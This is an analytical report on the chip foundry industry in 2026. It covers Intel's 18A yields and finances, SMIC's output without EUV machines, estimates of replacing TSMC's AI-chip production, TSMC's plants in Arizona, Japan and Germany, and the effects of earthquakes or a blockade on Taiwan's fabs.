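Intel began volume production on 18A, its newest process, in the second half of 2025. It uses 18A for laptop processors and a server processor. Intel also makes some of the laptop chips with ASML's newest EUV machines, known as High-NA, which can print finer features (Intel 2026). TSMC plans to start using these machines in 2030. Its chief executive, Wei, said in October that waiting would not put the company at a disadvantage.

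Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said on 18 November that 18A's yield was "now at 70%", but did not say what he was measuring. As 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026) explains, the figure could mean the share of chips that pass basic electrical tests, the share that also reach the required speed and power use, or the share that Intel can sell. The industry usually means the first, which is the easiest to achieve.

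Tan did not give the size of the chip either. Under the simple yield formula used earlier, a process that yields 70 percent on a chip of 1 square centimetre yields 24 percent on one of 4 square centimetres (0.7⁴) and 6 percent on one of 8 (0.7⁸). If the 70 percent referred to a chip of 2 square centimetres, the yield on the 8-square-centimetre chip would be 24 percent. The figure is therefore good news for Intel's laptop business but weak evidence about yields on AI processors made as one large chip.

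In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (2026) relayed a market report that 18A's yield had reached 85 percent and that AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI had placed orders. The orders remain unconfirmed. Tan gave a lower figure four months later, which makes the 85 percent doubtful unless the two figures measured different things.

The process is improving, though. In May, Tan said yields were rising by 7 to 8 percent a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). In October, he reported another double-digit improvement over the previous quarter.

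Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, relays a report that 18A production had reached up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites", which could mean 15,000 or 30,000 in total. Either would be substantial, but Intel needs most of its output for its own processors.

### Intel's outside customers and finances

Tan also announced in November that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that went into risk production in June. Risk production means making small batches to prove that a process works. Intel has not named the customer, but the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P. Stan notes that Intel did not explain how the new deal differs from that one. Reports have also linked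 Apple to the process, but neither company has confirmed a deal.

On the same day, Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use EMIB, Intel's advanced packaging method, for chips it designs for its own data centres. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that the companies did not say which chip would use it, when, or at what price. 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, points out that the packaging deal is separate from the 18A-P contract. Packaging could help sooner than a new process, because a designer may be able to have one company make its processor and another package it.

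Intel's foundry business with outside customers is still small. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but it also lists $6.3 billion of sales between Intel's own divisions, which the company subtracted from its total revenue. Most of those sales were presumably the foundry's work for Intel's product divisions, so outside customers probably paid only a few hundred million dollars. TSMC's revenue in the same quarter was $46.7 billion.

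Intel's foundry division also lost $1.85 billion in the quarter, or 28 percent of its revenue, according to *英特尔盘后大跌23%，第四季度业绩指引低于预期* (李, 2026). GlobalFoundries lost almost the same proportion in 2017, the year before it stopped developing leading-edge chip processes. Intel is in a stronger position because its own processor business gives its fabs steady orders. Its data-centre and PC divisions together earned more than $5 billion in operating profit in the same quarter.

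Intel expects to spend about $20 billion on capital investment in 2026, roughly a third of TSMC's budget, and much more in 2027. It spent about $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026. It raised $23 billion by selling new shares, which should help it through 2027, when its finance chief expects the company to spend more cash than it brings in.

The US government is now one of Intel's largest shareholders. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. Intel holds some of the shares in escrow and releases them to the Commerce Department as Intel receives money for a secure chipmaking programme. Intel's rising share price made the shares it still owed more valuable, so the company recorded a non-cash loss of $13.6 billion on them in the first half of 2026. This was most of its total loss for the period.

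Owning a stake in Intel gives the U.S. government a reason to want the company's foundry to succeed, but it doesn't bring in customers. Intel lists the government's ownership among its business risks. Intel received $167 million in government incentives for capital projects in the first half of 2026, down from $964 million a year earlier.

### Why Intel has little room for AI chips

Intel is struggling to make enough of the ordinary server processors that AI data centres also need. Revenue from its data-centre products rose 78 percent in a year, but the Intel 3 process, which makes many of these processors, has no spare capacity. Intel expects the shortage to last into 2028. The industry is also short of high-grade substrates, the bases on which companies mount packaged chips. This limits Intel's EMIB packaging technology, so Microsoft and other new packaging customers will compete with Intel's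 own products for materials.

Weak PC sales could free some 18A wafers. Intel expects revenue from its PC division to fall by more than 20 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2026, and expects the slowdown to last at least until mid-2027. But Intel's newest server processors also use 18A and could take up much of that capacity.

Intel's fabs are vulnerable to accidents too. An explosion at its plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel, stopped production for about two weeks in October. Intel estimated that the accident would cost it $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter, mostly from older server processors.

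Intel's next process, 14A, may be more important to a large AI customer. Intel plans to put it into volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). In October it gave some customers version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, the set of files that engineers need to design chips for the process. This allowed designers to begin serious work, but Intel had not named an outside customer for large volumes. A bank analyst asked in October when outside revenue would be large enough to forecast, but Tan gave no date.

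### Terafab and Rapidus

Terafab is a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies SpaceX, xAI and Tesla. Intel joined the project in 2026 and is to supply its 14A process, according to *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel’s Foundry Business* (Mujtaba, 2026). Terafab could sell to Musk's companies, which need AI chips themselves, while most new chipmakers lack such a buyer. But Intel does not expect to make 14A chips in volume before 2028, so Terafab is unlikely to supply many chips before then.

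In October 2026, Wei said TSMC was also talking to Terafab about whether it could use some of the capacity. The talks were at an early stage. When an analyst asked who would own and run the plant, Wei said various arrangements were possible but TSMC would have to operate it, according to 张.

Terafab would give chip designers an alternative to TSMC if Intel ran it, or if Musk's companies ran it using Intel's process. If TSMC ran it, designers would gain another source outside Taiwan but still depend on the same company. Intel's and TSMC's processes also need different chip designs and equipment settings, so Terafab could not simply switch its production lines from one to the other.

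Rapidus faces the same problems as any new foundry. It was not among the ten largest foundries in the second quarter of 2026, when the tenth-largest had revenue of only $432 million. Rapidus could still supply companies that want small numbers of specialised chips, but it would need years of large orders to replace much of TSMC's AI chip output.

### What China can make without EUV

SMIC, which makes the processors for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, so it has to print fine patterns with an older kind of lithography. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from

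half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The constant k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a repeating pattern.

The best machines without EUV use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. At the theoretical limit, they can print a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, or one line every 72 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, which gives a half-pitch limit of about 10 nanometres. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre, too close to print in one exposure without EUV.

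A fab can get around this by printing the pattern in stages. It can expose every second line, then the lines in between. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one, or four if the process is repeated.

TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, so the method can work commercially. SMIC sells 7-nanometre chips too. A 5-nanometre process is possible in principle with the same machines, but it needs more of these steps because its lines are closer together.

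The additional steps reduce output even before any chip fails. Suppose a fab's lithography machines can make 6 million exposures a month. If each wafer needs 60 exposures, the fab can process 100,000 wafers a month. If ten of the layers now need three exposures instead of one, each wafer needs 80 exposures, and the same machines can process only 75,000 wafers.

Yield also falls, as Intel found at 10 nanometres. Each new pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If yield in this example dropped from 60 to 30 percent, the fab would make 63 percent fewer good chips than before. Chinese buyers may accept the higher cost if they can't get better chips elsewhere, but a company that could buy from TSMC would have little reason to.

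### How many AI chips China makes

SMIC and Huawei do not publish the figures needed to count their AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate several of them and combine the results:

accelerators = wafers × processors per wafer × yield ÷ processors per accelerator

Estimates of SMIC's accelerator output can differ widely because disagreements about yield and about how many wafers go to AI multiply. If 64 large processors fit on a wafer and each accelerator uses two, every 1,000 wafers a month produce about 77,000 accelerators a year at a 20 percent yield and about 154,000 at 40 percent. An observer who assumes the higher yield and also thinks SMIC sets aside twice as many wafers for AI will arrive at a total four times as large.

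Observers may also be counting different things. Processors that leave the fab still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become finished accelerators. A shortage of HBM, which comes mainly from South Korean and American companies, could therefore limit Huawei's output even if SMIC made more processors. Sales in a given year can include chips made in earlier years. Estimates of computing power also differ from chip counts, because two older accelerators may do less work than one new one.

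SMIC's revenue was $3.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $12 billion a year. Even if all of that came from AI processors, it would be only about a third of TSMC's accelerator revenue, and much of SMIC's business is in other chips.

SMIC's revenue grew by 20 percent in that quarter. Evertiq attributes the growth mainly to early orders for PCs and other consumer products, and also to supporting chips for AI systems, server networking and flash memory. This makes the growth weak evidence of a surge in accelerators.

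SMIC could make China less dependent on TSMC without helping most of TSMC's current customers. If TSMC stopped production, Huawei and other Chinese companies would get SMIC's advanced wafers first. American cloud companies would have to rely on Samsung and Intel.

### How much of TSMC's AI output could others replace?

The following calculation assumes that all of TSMC's AI production, including its packaging and its plants abroad, stops at the end of 2026, while memory, materials and equipment from other companies remain available. It compares the number of additional accelerators Samsung and Intel could make with the number TSMC made in 2026. It excludes chips the two companies already make for AI customers, because those would not replace TSMC's lost production.

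TSMC earns about $34 billion a year from accelerators. If 30 percent of that comes from packaging and testing and an average wafer sells for $20,000, TSMC processes about 100,000 wafers a month for accelerators.

Any figure for Samsung's advanced capacity is a guess. If half of its foundry revenue came from advanced wafers at $15,000 each, it would process about 35,000 of them a month. Intel's reported output on its 18A process is between 15,000 and 30,000 wafers a month, so 25,000 is a reasonable estimate. Together, the two companies have capacity for about 60,000 wafers a month. This total excludes Intel's Intel 3 process, which has no spare capacity.

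| Assumption or result | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month at Samsung and Intel | 60,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Share used to replace TSMC's accelerators | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Good chips per wafer, compared with TSMC | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Replacement processors, compared with TSMC's 2026 output | 3% | 23% | 72% |
| Replacement packaging, compared with TSMC's 2026 output | 5% | 20% | 75% |
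| Finished accelerators, compared with TSMC's 2026 output | 3% | 20% | 72% |

Each figure in the last row is the smaller of the two above it. After one year, hardly any chip designers would have finished moving their designs, since even a hurried move takes about two years, so Samsung and Intel could only make more of the AI chips they already had designs for. After three years, many designs would be ready, but packaging would limit output. After five years, the fabs that the two companies started after the interruption could be running at good yields.

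Tripling capacity in five years would be difficult but possible. If capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs $500 million, adding 120,000 would cost $60 billion, about three times Intel's capital expenditure for 2026. If one EUV machine supports 2,000 wafers a month, the new fabs would need 60 machines, about 15 months of ASML's deliveries at the 2025 rate. TSMC would no longer be competing for these machines. Finding enough engineers and raising yields could take longer than buying the machines.

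The five-year result is the least certain. If the companies only doubled their capacity, used 40 percent of it for accelerators and got 70 percent as many good chips per wafer as TSMC, they would replace about a third of TSMC's 2026 output. With 200,000 wafers a month, 60 percent of them for accelerators and 85 percent as many good chips per wafer as TSMC, they could replace all of it if packaging kept up. The one-year result is more certain because money can't quickly produce new designs and working fabs.

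Moving wafers to accelerators would also create shortages of other chips. Intel would have fewer wafers for the server processors that AI data centres need, and Samsung would have fewer for phone chips and for the logic chips in its HBM. If Intel converted too much of its capacity, cloud companies could have accelerators but too few processors to run the servers around them.

Buyers would also compare this output with what TSMC had promised them for later years, not with what it made in 2026. At TSMC's forecast growth rate, its accelerator revenue in 2029 would be almost four times its 2026 level. If output grew at the same pace, a fifth of the 2026 output would be about 5 percent of what buyers had expected for 2029.

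## TSMC's factories outside Taiwan

TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona and plans to make many more there, but moving production doesn't by itself make a region independent of Taiwan. A new fab abroad may not use TSMC's newest node, because Taiwan's government restricts where it can be installed. To operate independently, a site would also need its own engineers, masks, packaging, spare parts and research. At the end of 2026, TSMC's most advanced working fab abroad is two nodes behind its fabs in Taiwan, and TSMC can't turn that fab's wafers into finished AI accelerators without sending them to Taiwan.

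### The Arizona pledges

TSMC's plan for Arizona has grown to 22 times its original size in six years. The totals below include everything pledged earlier.

| Announced | Total | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
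| July 2026 | $265 billion | At least four more fabs and packaging plants |

The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 plants in the latest version. Neither the department nor TSMC has given a completion date.

On 4 December 2026, at a ceremony for the fifth Arizona fab, President Trump said that TSMC had added another $100 billion and that the total would reach $365 billion. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, twice gave the total as $265 billion before Trump whispered the higher number in his ear. A TSMC spokesperson then told the *Arizona Republic* that the total was still $265 billion, and TSMC has pledged nothing new since July.

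The White House repeated the $365 billion figure the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) attributes the new pledge to Wei. Wei had joked at the ceremony that he had to add $100 billion every time he met the president, which may explain the confusion. The right figure to use is $265 billion, since the money is TSMC's and the company stands by that amount.

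The job forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The White House expects the project to create more than 100,000 direct jobs, including 43,000 in construction. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs at its first three fabs. At 2,000 per plant, 12 plants would employ about 24,000 people.

### What TSMC has spent and built so far

Even $265 billion is more than TSMC's worldwide capital expenditure of about $208 billion from 2021 to September 2026, so most of the pledge is still unspent. TSMC's quarterly results don't show how much it has spent in Arizona, but the state of the buildings allows a rough estimate.

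A rough estimate is that TSMC has spent $42 billion on its three Arizona fabs, or a sixth of the pledge, though the true figure could easily be $10 billion higher or lower. The $65 billion plan for the three averages about $22 billion each. A similar plant in Texas is listed at $22.6 billion in a tax filing, including $14 billion for tools and equipment. The first Arizona fab is in production, so TSMC has presumably paid for nearly all of it. The second building is complete and TSMC is installing the machines. If it has paid for half of them, it has spent about $16 billion there. If it has also paid for half of the third building, that adds about $4 billion.

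The table shows the main plants abroad. TSMC also has older and smaller operations in China and in Washington State.

| Plant | Technology | Status in December 2026 | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | In production | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Built; TSMC is installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16, a 1.6-nanometre node based on N2 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
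| Arizona, fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early construction work | No date |
| Arizona, fifth fab | 2 nanometres or below | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Under construction | Before 2029 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Mature nodes and 12 to 16 nanometres | In production | End of 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | N3 | Under construction | 2028 |
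| Dresden, Germany | Mature nodes and 12 to 16 nanometres | Under construction | Planned for late 2027, depending on demand |
| Brazos County, Texas | 2 nanometres or below | Under study | 2031 if TSMC goes ahead |

The first Arizona fab makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. Speed has been a bigger problem. TSMC began building the second fab in December 2022 and expected it to start production in 2026, Focus Taiwan reported at the time. The start date later slipped, but TSMC has since moved it up to the third quarter of 2027 because of strong demand, according to 张.

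The first fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will take nearly five. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) dates the start of the third to spring 2025, so it should open between late 2028 and early 2030. At the same pace, the fifth would open between mid-2030 and late 2031. Much of the $265 billion will therefore not add to the supply of chips this decade.

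Packaging started even later. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* cites a Reuters report in which Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the company aims to have CoWoS there before 2029. The second Arizona fab could therefore run for more than a year before TSMC can package its wafers on the same site. Amkor's nearby plant could shorten that gap.

### Japan, Germany and Texas

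The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab serve mainly carmakers, industrial companies and buyers of image sensors. In July TSMC listed both among the places where it was adding mature capacity. The Dresden project costs €10 billion in total and won't make AI chips (Stan, 2026, *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*). These plants would help European and Japanese manufacturers through a shortage like the one in 2021, but they don't help AI developers.

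TSMC has upgraded its plan for the second Kumamoto fab to N3, the node that many accelerators now use. The fab will give chip designers a source of N3 wafers outside Taiwan and the United States.

In October, Wei said TSMC had sent a team to Texas to assess sites, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC has since applied for tax relief on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, home of Texas A&M University. 羅 (2026), in *台積電擬砸226億美元 德州再建2奈米廠*, explains that a state programme can reduce a large project's school property taxes for up to ten years. The state comptroller reviews the application first, then the local school district considers it. TSMC makes its own decision only after that, and construction could begin in 2027.

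The filing for TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan puts most of the spending on equipment in 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). Another possible site is Sherman, north of Dallas, where state documents describe a $45 billion project for two fabs by an unnamed manufacturer (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman*). The two proposals may be alternatives, so adding them together could overstate TSMC's plans. Expansion in Arizona beyond the existing plan is on hold while TSMC considers Texas (Mencinger, 2026, *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*).

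### How much leading-edge capacity will be abroad

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each node, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. N3 and N2 brought in 41 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $17 billion. At $25,000 a wafer, that is roughly 220,000 wafers a month, all made in Taiwan.

The estimate below covers N3 and newer nodes, and comparable processes at Samsung and Intel. It assumes each fab abroad takes about a year and a half to reach its full capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. It also assumes capacity in Taiwan grows by nearly 30 percent a year through 2028 and by just under 20 percent a year after that.

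| Wafers a month at the end of the year | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan | 390,000 | 550,000 |
| TSMC in Arizona | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| TSMC in Kumamoto | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Samsung and Intel, outside Taiwan | 80,000 | 110,000 |
| **Share of TSMC's capacity outside Taiwan** | **9%** | **17%** |
| **Share of all three companies' capacity outside Taiwan** | **24%** | **29%** |

Delays would change the 2030 share. If the fourth Arizona fab were not yet open, 14 percent of TSMC's capacity would be abroad. If capacity in Taiwan reached only 450,000 wafers a month, perhaps because of electricity shortages, the figure would be 20 percent. On any of these assumptions, TSMC will have more leading-edge capacity in Taiwan in 2030 than it has in the whole world today.

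TSMC's own target is higher but has no date. The City of Phoenix reports that around 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete. TSMC gave the same percentage in April 2025, when it planned to invest $165 billion there. It has since enlarged its plans for both Arizona and Taiwan, so Arizona's share will not necessarily grow.

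### Subsidies, tariffs and the trade agreement

The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act in November 2024. The grants cover about 10 percent of the expected cost of the first three Arizona fabs, and TSMC receives the money in stages as it meets construction and production targets. Other governments have offered a larger share of the cost of their projects. Germany agreed to pay half the cost of the Dresden fab, and Japan offered about ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) for the two Kumamoto fabs.

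A tax credit is probably worth more to TSMC than the American grants. Congress raised the credit for investment in US chip plants from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. If all the spending on a $22.6 billion fab qualified, the credit would be worth $7.9 billion. As passed, the law covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. That deadline may have influenced the timing of the December ceremony in Arizona. A Texas fab begun in 2027 would miss it unless Congress extended the credit.

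TSMC raised its pledges by $200 billion after the CHIPS award without any new grant, so the grants can't be the main reason for them. Wei has cited demand from American customers, and the threat of tariffs probably mattered too. In August 2025, Trump spoke of a 100 percent tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building plants in the United States. The tariff he introduced in January 2026 was much narrower, putting 25 percent on certain advanced AI chips and exempting those for American data centres.

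The United States and Taiwan announced a trade and investment agreement the next day. The United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee a further $250 billion of credit. The US Department of Commerce now describes the second sum as "additional Taiwan investment", but Taiwan's government would have to pay only if borrowers defaulted. TSMC's pledge presumably counts towards the first $250 billion, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

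The agreement also ties tariff relief to construction. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A fab planned for 30,000 wafers a month would allow imports equal to 75,000 wafers a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. This lets TSMC keep supplying American customers from Taiwan and gives it a reason to start another fab whenever it finishes one.

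The two governments signed a fuller agreement in February 2026. About a week later, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's general tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling took away much of what Taiwan had gained, because it struck down the tariff that the agreement had reduced. It did not affect chip tariffs, which rest on a separate national-security law. The investment promises were still in place in July, when the Commerce Department credited the agreement with TSMC's additional $100 billion.

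### What it costs to make chips abroad

Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in the United States than in Taiwan range from about 5 to 50 percent, partly because they measure different things. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) cites the same range. These figures compare the prices AMD pays, and TSMC may absorb some of the additional cost. SIA and BCG estimated in 2020 that building a fab in the United States and running it for ten years cost about 30 percent more than in Taiwan, with government incentives accounting for much of the gap. Morris Chang put the difference at 50 percent in 2022, before TSMC had made any chips in Arizona.

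In October TSMC expected its new plants abroad to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points a year over the next several years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points is $3.5 billion and 4 points is $7 billion. TSMC can afford either amount because its gross margin is 66 percent.

These figures can also give a rough idea of the cost per wafer:

margin lost = share of sales from new plants abroad × (margin in Taiwan − margin abroad)

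If the new plants bring in 5 percent of sales and lower the company's margin by 2 points, their own margin must be 40 points lower than Taiwan's. If plants in Taiwan spend $32 on production for every $100 of sales, plants abroad spend $72, more than twice as much. That difference is far above Su's 20 percent, but it includes the cost of starting up new fabs, and Kumamoto's mature chips would earn a lower margin anywhere. If plants abroad later bring in 15 percent of sales and lower the company's margin by 4 points, the gap will have narrowed to about 27 points. The plants can therefore reduce the company's margin more as their share of sales grows, even if each wafer they make becomes cheaper.

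Profit at TSMC's Arizona subsidiary has been uneven. It fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Borecraft cites a May 2026 DigiTimes commentary that put the subsidiary's profit higher than SMIC's and UMC's combined. TSMC decides how to divide income and costs among its companies, so Arizona's effect on TSMC's overall margin is better evidence of performance than the subsidiary's profit.

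### What Taiwan keeps at home

Taiwan's government supports TSMC's growth abroad as long as the company keeps its newest technology and most of its capacity on the island. When TSMC announced the additional $100 billion in July, Taiwan's cabinet said that it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States and that it also backed more fabs at home (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*).

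The government can enforce this preference because large investments abroad need its approval. Taiwan also lists the technology for making chips at 14 nanometres and below as a national core technology, and people who steal it for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 12 years. In late 2025, officials said they would apply an "N-2" rule, which limits fabs abroad to technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. The previous rule required a gap of one generation.

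The new rule's strictness depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's main nodes are N3, N2 and A14, which is due to enter production in Taiwan in 2028. If only those count, N2 is one generation behind A14, and Arizona would have to wait for the node after A14 before making N2 chips. If A16 also counts as a generation, N2 is two behind A14, and the third Arizona fab could open on schedule. Officials have an interest in leaving this vague, since a strict count would put Taiwan in conflict with the United States.

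TSMC plans to make 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan from 2028, before its fifth Arizona fab could open. It is therefore very unlikely that the fab will be the first anywhere to make them, as Trump said it would be, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). Arizona is expected to concentrate on nodes from 2 to 1.6 nanometres, while 1.4-nanometre production stays centred in Taiwan, according to an Economic Daily News report relayed by TrendForce.

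The two governments also disagree about how much of the industry should move. Lutnick said in January 2026 that he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. On the estimate above, Arizona will have about 12 percent of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2030. Wei's position is closer to Taiwan's. He told analysts in January that a significant share of 2-nanometre capacity would be in the United States but that Taiwan would remain the main base, according to a summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Some people in Taiwan worry that even this much relocation gives other countries less reason to defend the island.

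### Arizona cut off from Taiwan

SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that TSMC wants to build an "independent Gigafab cluster" in Arizona. TSMC uses "Gigafab" for a site that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month. A site that large could support its own suppliers and repair workshops, but it could still rely on Taiwan in other ways.

Suppose that all travel, shipping and communication between Arizona and Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, while trade with the rest of the world continued. The table gives rough estimates of how long the Arizona site could cope with each loss.

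| What Arizona would lose | How long it could cope | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | It could finish no accelerators from the first day | Amkor from 2028; TSMC's own plant before 2029 |
| Help from engineers in Taiwan | Weeks, until a difficult fault occurred | Local staff and the toolmakers' engineers |
| Chemicals and parts from Taiwan | One to three months | American, Japanese and South Korean suppliers |
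| New masks | A year or more for existing products | Mask makers in the United States and Japan |
| Research | Several years | A planned research centre in Arizona |

In 2024, about half of the Arizona site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. If the site were cut off from Taiwan, they would still be there and could run the fab from day to day. They would most need help from engineers in Taiwan when yields suddenly fell, because those engineers have seen the same process fail in many more ways on much larger production lines.

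Most of the machines in these factories come from companies outside Taiwan. In 2022, TSMC named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML and ASM of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan among its Arizona suppliers. These companies could keep sending engineers and spare parts if shipments from Taiwan stopped. Cheaper supplies, such as chemicals, might cause more trouble. Wei said in 2025 that TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona because American acid was too expensive. The United States makes plenty of sulphuric acid, but a fab needs it extremely pure and has to test a new supplier's product before using it.

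TSMC makes most of its advanced masks in Taiwan. If that supply were cut off, the Arizona site could keep using the masks it already had, with regular cleaning and inspection, but could not start a new product until it found another mask maker. The Texas filing includes a mask shop inside the fab, so TSMC may intend its later American sites to rely less on Taiwan.

TSMC's Arizona site could keep making N4 wafers without research in Taiwan, since the process already works. It would have trouble bringing the second fab's N3 lines into production, and it would have no source of new nodes. A research centre in Arizona could take over some of the research, but Taiwan's rules limit how much of the newest technology it may use.

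The first fab could probably keep running for a year or more with help from its suppliers and the US government, at lower output and with some interruptions. Its wafers would be of little use to AI developers at first. If the fab processes 25,000 wafers a month and half are for accelerators, it makes about an eighth of the estimated 100,000 wafers a month that TSMC uses for accelerators. Without CoWoS, those wafers would go into storage unless Nvidia redesigned its products for Intel's or Amkor's packaging.

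The same cut-off in 2030 would do less damage. By then Arizona should have three or four working fabs and its own CoWoS plant, so it could deliver finished accelerators as long as memory kept arriving from South Korea. It could keep making the same chips for customers whose masks were already on site. But TSMC's newest node and more than 80 percent of its leading-edge capacity would still be in Taiwan.

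## What an interruption of Taiwan's output would do

An earthquake can stop TSMC's fabs in Taiwan for a few days, and a war could stop them for years. The harm to chip buyers depends mostly on how long production stops and whether the fabs still work afterwards. The durations in the table are rough judgements based on past accidents and the time it takes to make a wafer or build a fab.

| Cause | Likely loss of production | What recovery requires |
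|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or short power failure | Hours to about a week | Electricity, repairs and new wafers |
| Drought | Small so far | Rain, water tankers and recycling |
| Fuel shortage | Weeks or months of reduced output | New fuel shipments |
| Chinese inspections of ships and aircraft | Delays, or more if carriers stay away | Safe passage |
| Full blockade | As long as it lasts, plus several months | Fuel, materials and a restart of the fabs |
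| War with damage to fabs | Years | New fabs, machines and engineers |

### Earthquakes, droughts and power failures

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 killed more than 2,400 people in Taiwan. The science park in Hsinchu had 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's. Semiconductor Digest reported that TSMC's buildings and its air, water and power systems withstood the shaking, but the grid failed. TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and all of it on the fifth. Wafer production was 20 percent of normal on the fifth day and 90 percent on the eighth. If TSMC made nothing before the fifth day and output then rose steadily, it lost about six days of production, or 1.6 percent of a year's.

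Standby generators let staff shut the machines down in an orderly way, but production could not resume until the grid supplied full power again (TSMC 1999). UMC, the other large foundry in Hsinchu, had 90 percent of its machines running again six days after the earthquake and expected to lose about a quarter of the month's revenue (UMC 1999).

In April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit Taiwan, its strongest in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The power stayed on and the EUV machines were undamaged. The company scrapped some wafers and lost about NT$3 billion ($93 million) after insurance, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

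A weaker earthquake in January 2025, of magnitude 6.4, cost more. It struck closer to the fabs in the south, and TSMC put the loss at NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* relayed an estimate of how many wafers were in process at the time. An earthquake in December 2025 caused only minor losses. *TSMC's secret behind countering quake risks*, by Chen and Chen, credits precautions that TSMC adopted after 1999.

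None of these earthquakes struck directly beneath one of TSMC's main sites, so they don't show how badly the worst case would damage the fabs. But the sites are spread along the length of the island, and a single earthquake is unlikely to wreck all of them.

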